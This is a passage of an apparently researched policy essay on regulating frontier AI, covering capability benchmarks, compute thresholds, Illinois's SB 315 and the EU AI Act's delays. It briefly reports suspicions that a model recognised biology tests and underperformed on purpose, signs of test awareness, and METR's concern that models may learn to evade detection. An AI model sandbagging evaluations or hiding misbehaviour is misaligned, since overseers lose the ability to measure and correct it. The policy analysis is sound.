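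Lawmakers could allow for the uncertainty by using the interval instead of the single estimate, but whether Sol was covered would then depend on where they placed the burden of proof. Under both of the methods for which METR gave an interval, Sol would be exempt if the duties applied only when the whole interval lay above 24 hours, and covered if they applied unless the whole interval lay below 24 hours.

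METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be correct, but a company could contest such a judgement more easily than a number written into a statute.

### Test tasks and real work

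The horizon may also be a poor guide to what models can do outside the test. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and seldom involve other people. The contractors it timed also lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project, so they probably take longer than an insider.

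Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. He finds that models at OpenAI succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about 9 minutes. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. Part of the gap arises because company tasks are timed by how long an insider would need. Naam estimates that this effect is up to tenfold, which would still leave the benchmark figures three or four times too long.

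Performance also varies by type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Models also showed weak judgement in METR's November tests, where they designed new AI evaluations that METR's staff did not consider useful in any case.

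Tests with checkable answers may be a better guide to a system's hacking ability than to its research ability. An attacker who breaks into a network usually knows at once that the attempt worked. Choosing a good research direction takes judgement, and nobody may know for months whether the choice was right. How much the limits of these tests weaken a capability trigger therefore depends on the harm.

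### A mathematics benchmark that models have outgrown

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of difficult mathematics problems. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* says the problems take experts hours or days, and puts the best score at about 25 per cent in late 2025. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, the best model scored about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98 per cent. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models.

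The two scores come from different versions of the test. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, but Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 has 43. The correction dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch, 2026). Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but the rise is too large for them to explain most of it.

A law written in July 2025 with a threshold of 50 per cent on Tier 4 would have covered no model at first. Fourteen months later it would have covered Astra, but officials could not have used the test to tell whether the next model was more capable. The threshold would also have had little to do with danger, because skill at research mathematics may help somebody break codes but is weak evidence that a model can help with most other kinds of attack.

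### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests a capability much closer to actual harm. In its simulation "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps, beginning with reconnaissance, to take over a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

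A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A law that required testing only when a company announced a new model could miss such an improvement.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in about another quarter. Chance could explain the rise from 3 to 6, but the result on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

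The score also depends on how many tokens, or word fragments, the tester lets the model process. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a failure may show only that the limit was too low. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. When the earlier Mythos Preview failed at "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

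Success is easier to interpret than failure, but this result is limited because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but was uncertain how well it could attack well-defended ones. The Decoder reports that AISI is building harder simulations with active defences.

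A legislature would still have to choose the success rate that triggers a duty. A 30 per cent success rate is too low for an accountant, but enough for a criminal who can attack ten companies and profit from three. For attacks that are easy to repeat, a 50 per cent threshold would trigger the duty only after systems had become useful to criminals.

### The levels that companies set for themselves

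AI companies already use capability triggers in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels, High and Critical, in each of several areas of risk. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes Critical as the ability to find unknown flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely without help. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

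Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for help with novel ones that could do far more damage. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2. That classification depends on how much help is enough and what makes a weapon novel, and no single score can determine either.

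At both companies, the developer decides whether a model has reached a level. According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI "determined" in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons. Outside testers informed the decision but disagreed with one another. In biology, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. In cybersecurity, AISI placed the model at the frontier, but the testing firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and underperformed on purpose. OpenAI reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being tested, but this doesn't prove that it underperformed deliberately.

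Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. It then invited METR to check, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the 11-week investigation that followed. METR's best estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Because the range extends well to either side of two, Anthropic could dispute Cotra's view without rejecting METR's evidence.

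A company can also restrict work on a model before it is sure of the model's capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, so acting on the weaker standard of proof brought the controls forward by more than three weeks.

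A law with a "cannot rule out" standard would impose duties on a developer unless it could show that its model lacks a given capability. This would remove the incentive to test badly, since poor tests would leave the developer with more duties. But a saturated benchmark or a simulation without defenders cannot show that a capability is absent. Unless the law says what evidence is enough, the duties could apply to nearly every strong model rather than only the dangerous ones.

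### Whether weak measurement defeats capability triggers

The argument for capability triggers is that they target what lawmakers fear. Unlike a threshold based on spending or training compute, they would cover a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply and exclude a large company with a harmless one. But the choice of scoring convention can put the same model on either side of a threshold, as the case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. A court might reasonably refuse to uphold a fine that depended on that choice.

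Independent testers would help with the conflict of interest if the companies do not control what they publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For its study of Anthropic, METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which the company said was to avoid helping competitors. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence in confidence could check the conclusions without publishing the secrets. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has since agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. That arrangement is voluntary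 and does not give a regulator a legal right to see the evidence.

A test is no more accurate because an independent party runs it, so rules that take effect before a danger is confirmed are still useful where the harm would be irreversible. If a model may be able to attack critical infrastructure, an unnecessary month of strict security would do much less harm than the theft of a copy. Needlessly keeping a useful product off the market indefinitely would do more harm, so lawmakers could accept weak evidence for temporary security measures but require stronger evidence for a lasting ban.

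Other duties need no capability threshold. A law can require large developers to protect their weights, report serious incidents and publish their test results, whatever the scores are. OpenAI itself argues that laboratories should have to track and report signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Such duties would also have been useful in Sol's case. OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use and its willingness to share incidents reassured METR about the company's ability to catch dangerous behaviour. METR adds that if later models misbehave less, they may just have learned to avoid detection, and that checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

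## How fast AI changes and how fast rules can

Lawmakers often write AI rules for existing models and end up applying them to models that appear years later. The pacing problem is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, take the term from Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant, who complain that suitable rules are rarely ready when a new technology begins to affect society. Currie, Leimeister and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, define it as innovation outpacing regulatory capacity.

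David Collingridge described a different difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a new technology, but it doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Rapid change and entrenchment often occur together, but they don't have to. Leaded petrol hardly changed for fifty years, so legislators had plenty of time to keep up with it. They struggled to regulate it because refiners and carmakers had spent those years building around lead. The US export rules on high-performance computers had almost the opposite problem. Officials knew which machines they wanted to keep from foreign buyers, but faster chips kept making their threshold obsolete.

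A legislature that could pass a law in a week would escape the pacing problem but still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would have to guess which harms to prevent. Waiting for better evidence makes the guess easier, but the technology becomes more entrenched in the meantime.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with tiers of duties based on how risky each use was. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the EU institutions were still negotiating, and general-purpose models didn't fit any of the tiers because they have many uses rather than one. The negotiators added a chapter for them. Reuel and Undheim think the Act might have been largely ineffective for such models if they had become widespread after it became law. That may be too pessimistic, since the EU amended the Act within two years of publishing it, but the negotiators were lucky that they could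 still change the text.

### From signature to first audit in Illinois

Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The audit duty therefore starts nearly 18 months after the signing at the earliest.

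METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of how much could change in that period. If the horizon doubles every d days, then over t days it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(t / d)

The result depends heavily on the doubling time chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but 89 days for the period since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) calculates 4.2 months from METR's 80 per cent horizons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also puts the doubling time at roughly four months. The table applies each rate to a model that starts with a horizon of 16 hours.

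| Doubling time | Source | Growth in 544 days | Horizon on 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, 2019 to 2025 | 6-fold | 94 hours, or over two working weeks |
| 4 months | AISI and Anthropic | 22-fold | 354 hours, or about nine working weeks |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 69-fold | 1,107 hours, or over six working months |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and a horizon 22 times as long does not make a model 22 times as dangerous. The 89-day rate comes from a short period, and METR later revised its method, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The starting point of 16 hours is also where METR's older tasks stopped giving reliable measurements. An exponential trend continues only if developers keep adding chips, money and better methods at a similar pace.

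Even so, a law that described the dangerous models of July 2026 in detail would probably describe the wrong ones by January 2028. SB 315 mostly avoids this by leaving the details to the developer. Each large developer must write a safety framework that explains how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the company complies, so the standard can change as the models do. But a developer can also relax its standard, as long as it explains why.

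The law's incident reporting rules work faster than its audits. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* lists these duties among the measures that take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois should have a year of incident reports before the first auditor begins work, which may help auditors decide where to look.

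The legislature fixed the remaining parts in the statute, including a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which efficiency improvements can undermine. The state's emergency management agency must recommend updates in a public report every year, but the first report is not due until January 2029. By then, even a seven-month doubling time would have produced 19-fold growth since the law was signed.

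Congress may also change the rules before any audit takes place. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Companies preparing for Illinois's audits can't yet be sure which rules they will face.

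### Longer tasks and automated AI research

Even if AI progress is slow enough for a rule to keep up, its direction can make the rule outdated. When a chatbot answers one question at a time, a law can reasonably require a person to check each answer that matters. But a person can't check every step when a model works alone on a task for a week, so a regulator has to rely more on limits to what the model can access, automatic monitoring, and records that somebody can examine afterwards.

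AI companies are also using their models to build the next ones. This could shorten the doubling times themselves. It also makes internal use more important, and most laws on AI products don't cover that. The companies' own figures show rapid change:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.
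- In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent six months earlier. The company used its own models to make these ratings.
- OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

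The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. If writing code takes up half of a project and a model does it instantly, the whole project finishes only twice as fast. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap among software developers. AI raised their coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

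Other evidence suggests that research judgement still holds the models back. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, though two cases are limited evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement.

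METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is consistent with both sets of evidence. A doubling is far less than one might infer from the 80 per cent figure, but a lawmaker who assumed the old pace would still greatly underestimate progress.

Forecasts of what comes next differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. Anthropic expects that, if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave about a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In July 2026, the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version.

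The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year of 2050 among experts who assume this will happen this century, and 2047 among forecasters with strong records. The institute thinks its median expert has substantially underestimated recent progress on benchmarks. By contrast with the faster forecasts, the philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work (2026).

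A legislature can act without deciding which forecasts are right. OpenAI's target date falls two months after Illinois's first audits can begin and five months before the EU's last high-risk rules apply. If OpenAI has even a modest chance of meeting that date, rules on internal research need to be ready before 2028, and they would impose little burden if the slow forecasts proved correct.

### The EU postpones rules that had not yet applied

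The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment that postponed them, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days earlier. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

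The European Union gave two reasons, late technical standards and late national authorities. A standard turns a general requirement, such as accuracy, into something an engineer can test, and a company that follows an official one can presume that it complies with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's staff update, recounts the standards' delay. The Commission requested them in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

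The people who had to make the high-risk rules usable couldn't meet the legislature's own deadlines. Advances in AI did not overtake the rules, and faster legislation would not have helped. A legislature that wants early rules also has to pay for standards and staff early.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start doesn't have to meet them until its maker significantly changes its design. The exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model, so a company that sells one unit in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones. For a slow-changing product, the exemption could last for years and give legal protection to the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described. It will probably end sooner for software that its makers redesign often.

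The same amendment shows that the EU can act quickly when the target is clear. After the Act became law, "nudification" apps that make fake sexual images of real people spread widely. The European Parliament added a ban on them to the amendment in March 2026. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, just over eight months after Parliament's vote, together with a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children. Both bans can start without a technical standard, and few people defend the products.

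### Barnett's argument for acting early

Postponing a rule does little lasting damage if a government can impose it later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues from six premises that governments may lose that chance with the most advanced AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but his argument requires only that governments might one day share that worry.

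1. Governments may conclude in future that frontier development is too dangerous to continue freely. The option to restrain it is valuable now, even if nobody yet wants to use it.
2. Training is much easier to restrain than inference. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a handful can run it.
3. Restraint on training needs conditions that largely hold today. Most AI computing power is in a few large data centres, a few factories make the chips, and the most capable models take enormous training runs.
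4. Present trends are eroding those conditions, and governments could not restore some of them.
5. Nobody can tell in advance which chip sale, discovery or model will close the last opportunity.
6. Measures that would preserve the option are fairly cheap today.

Barnett concludes that governments should take those measures now instead of waiting for a clear warning. He describes fifteen ways they could lose the option, rates how hard each would be to reverse, and sorts them into four groups.

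| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Continued gains in efficiency; new paradigms and heavier use of inference | Training across many small sites; failed limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without people | None | None |
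| Politics | None | Public dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

The pathways make one another worse. For example, if chips spread to places that no government tracks, any method of training across small sites becomes more dangerous. Barnett is particularly worried that someone will develop a dangerous model, even if they never release it. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and no developer can prove to a rival country that it has deleted them all.

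The fifth premise is the best supported. Testers could not agree whether Anthropic's models had already doubled the pace of research, so an official could hardly count on recognising a point of no return. The fourth premise depends on Barnett's own ratings, which are plausible for published weights but more debatable for politics, where one serious accident might reverse years of public enthusiasm.

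Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is also a problem. It includes models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help build such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. Current models already speed up AI research, so a critic could argue that companies have passed one of the points he wants governments to avoid, or that his definition is too loose to guide them.

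Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places, developing monitoring technology, requiring companies to report capabilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. Some of these measures would restrict chip buyers. He wants new chips to stop working unless their location can be verified, and he would steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it. The measures would prepare governments to limit research later, but they would not stop efficiency from improving in the meantime, and Barnett considers those gains almost impossible to undo.

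The argument best supports acquiring information and the means to act. It doesn't particularly support early rules on hiring or lending, which governments can tighten later without tracking chips. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring may matter less to a government content with liability rules or company reports.

### Slow adoption and early mistakes

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for regulators to observe harms and respond to them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products. A method can improve in months, but a hospital or bank has to test a product, retrain its staff and reorganise their work. Factory owners similarly took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.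 Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make institutions resilient than restrict who can build advanced AI.

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings from AI stayed at 37 per cent.

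Slow adoption offers little protection against a harm that needs only one adopter. A criminal group can use AI to attack a hospital without waiting for the hospital to retrain its staff. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, with no customers involved. AI companies also adopt their own products unusually quickly, as Anthropic's rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months suggests. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is therefore a good reason for patience about AI in offices and schools, but a weaker reason for patience about cyberattacks or automated AI research.

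A separate objection to acting early is that the first version of a law tends to stay. Companies hire staff to comply with it, standards bodies base their documents on its categories, and legislators become reluctant to reopen a deal that took years to negotiate. Raposo (2026) makes this complaint about the AI Act in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment delayed these demands without correcting them, so companies will face much the same flawed duties in 2027 as they would have faced in 2026.

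Colorado's experience suggests that early rules are less permanent than this objection assumes. In 2024 the state passed the country's first comprehensive AI statute, which required impact assessments and imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced the statute in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the new law instead requires notices, explanations of adverse decisions, and human review in some cases. Companies that had prepared for the old duties wasted some of their effort. It is also disputed whether Colorado corrected a mistake, because the privacy group EPIC thinks the new law removed important safety and testing requirements.

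Legislators can repeal a bad law, but they can't recall published model weights. Acting early therefore makes more sense where the harm of waiting would be permanent and the rule is easy to withdraw. A duty to report the location of large stocks of chips fits this description fairly well. A detailed code for hiring software doesn't, because it is hard to withdraw once companies have built their procedures around it, and legislators who wait can learn from the first few years of complaints.

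### Ways to keep a rule current

Reuel and Undheim recommend adaptive governance, in which officials expect to revise rules and collect the information they need to do so. They admit that this approach can lead to weak oversight, uncertainty for companies and capture by the industry. How serious those risks are depends on who can revise the rules and when.

With delegated updating, the legislature sets the aim and lets an agency change the details. For example, the EU amendment allows the Commission to revise the list of AI types that testing bodies use, with no need for a new law. This works well for lists and numbers that go out of date quickly. EU law permits this only for non-essential elements, so the Commission cannot use it to fix a law that regulates the wrong target. The agency also needs enough expertise of its own to avoid depending on the companies for every revision.

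A review date requires someone to reconsider the law at a set time. Illinois's yearly reports will do this from 2029, and the AI Act requires regular review of its list of banned practices. Reviews address Collingridge's dilemma better than delegation does, because the reviewer can ask whether the law targets the right harm. But a legislature can ignore the reviewer's findings, and a yearly review is slow if horizons double every four months.

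A sunset clause is stronger, because the law expires unless the legislature renews it. That protects against lasting mistakes and gives legislators a reason to look at the evidence, but it also lets opponents end the law by doing nothing. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. It renewed them repeatedly, then let some lapse in March 2020 when it failed to agree on another extension. A sunset clause is therefore reasonable for an experimental code on hiring but a poor fit for a duty to secure dangerous model weights, which remain dangerous after the law expires.

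Legislators can also make a duty start when a condition is met instead of on a fixed date. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the Commission's plan to do this for the AI Act's high-risk rules. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, duties would have started six months later for uses such as recruitment and twelve months later for AI in products, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

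Parliament replaced the condition with those same two dates, and the final law kept them. This gave companies certainty, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises them not to count on another extension if standards are late again. The duties also cannot begin sooner if the standards are ready early, but that drawback looks small because only one standard had been published by October 2026.

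A condition that triggers a legal duty is more useful when the regulated company can't delay it and officials can observe it. Illinois gives a company 90 days to arrange an audit once its models and revenue qualify, and both the company and officials can tell from records when that happens. A condition based on capability would follow the danger more closely but depend on disputed tests. A legislature could combine the two kinds of condition by setting a latest start date for the duty and letting a serious incident or a credible test result bring it forward. A poor test could then delay the duty only until that date.

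## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Lawmakers have often used training compute as a stand-in for capability, partly because developers can calculate it before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, describes its other advantages. Officials don't need an agreed test of danger, and outsiders can check the figure against records of chip use without learning how the model works. Compute also costs so much that a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

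The evidence that training compute tracks capability is strongest for one narrow skill, predicting the next fragment of text. Among 231 language models that Epoch AI analysed, those with larger training runs did this better. According to Erben and colleagues, compute predicts average performance across many tasks less well, and is an unreliable guide to performance on any one task. This is a serious weakness in a law about weapons or hacking, where a few specific skills matter most. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best indicator available before release, because a model seems to need substantial pretraining before later training can give it advanced skills.

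### The thresholds and their legal effect

| Training compute | Law | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | A model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, probably counts as general-purpose |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | The law presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that pose systemic risk |
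| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53; from January 2027, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer comes under the law, with the fullest duties for developers that also have large revenues |

The lowest of these thresholds comes from the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't count a model that can only transcribe speech or play chess as general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. Training a bigger model doesn't necessarily take more compute. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million weights took 1.3 × 10²³ operations because its developer trained it on 36 trillion word fragments, while a model with 3.8 billion weights took only 7.5 × 10²² because it was trained on 3.3 trillion.

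A provider can contest the presumption at 10²⁵. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and it can argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and cannot escape classification by pointing to its safeguards. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

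Pressure to revise the 10²⁵ threshold began before enforcement. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a revision, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The amendment that delayed the high-risk rules in July 2026 left the general-purpose rules on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In late November 2026, the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gave 10²⁵. The article requires the Commission to update the threshold when technical progress makes that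 necessary, and the Commission can do so without a new law.

### Calculating one model's compute

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion word fragments. The standard estimate of six operations per weight per fragment gives:

C ≈ 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations is just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the model crosses the threshold. Reinforcement learning would account for about 14 per cent of the total, which is realistic. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the compute for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was used after pretraining.

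A provider that planned the reinforcement learning from the start should notify the European Commission before pretraining begins, or within two weeks if it decides to add it later. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model, so the model's total training compute can keep rising after release. A provider therefore can't reset the count by renaming an updated model.

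Different rules apply if another company does the extra training. The European Commission says such a company becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, a threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ operations in this example. Even then, it only has to document its own changes and new data. Extra training of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore bring heavier duties for the original developer but normally none for a separate company, even if the model gained the same new skills.

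A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second at its peak. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would finish the pretraining in about 21 days.

The two methods often give different answers. In 23 comparisons that Erben and colleagues report, they differed by about 1.4-fold on average. If the hardware method gave 1.4 times the first estimate for the pretraining alone, the result would be over the threshold, at 1.26 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates and using their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 1.06 × 10²⁵, also over the threshold. The Commission instead lets providers choose their method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within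 30 per cent. A provider could therefore honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ for a model that actually took 1.17 × 10²⁵. Such errors can decide whether a model near the threshold is counted as over it, though they matter little for a model ten times above or below.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The exceptions make a considerable difference.

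| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's weights, in pretraining or later | Testing the finished model for weaknesses |
| Generating private training data, including samples that the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a separate model that scores this one's answers |
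| | Training a model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to produce all 100. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards the results, that compute doesn't count. A developer that rejects most of its data could plausibly describe the same process as selection or as a failed experiment. The exception for public data is odder, because a developer could publish its generated data and exclude the compute used to make it, although the model would learn the same things from it. The Commission made this exception because developers may be unable to tell public generated text from other text on the web.

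Erben and colleagues propose a different test, which counts computation that directly updates the final model's weights or produces training material tailored to the model's current state. It excludes computation used to make a dataset that other developers could reuse. The test does not depend on whether data is public, but a developer may find it hard to say how reusable a dataset is.

They also warn that any definition encourages developers to design around it. For example, counting all the compute used to train merged models could discourage a useful technique, because the total includes the compute of both models but merging doesn't increase capabilities to match.

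### How efficiency weakens a threshold

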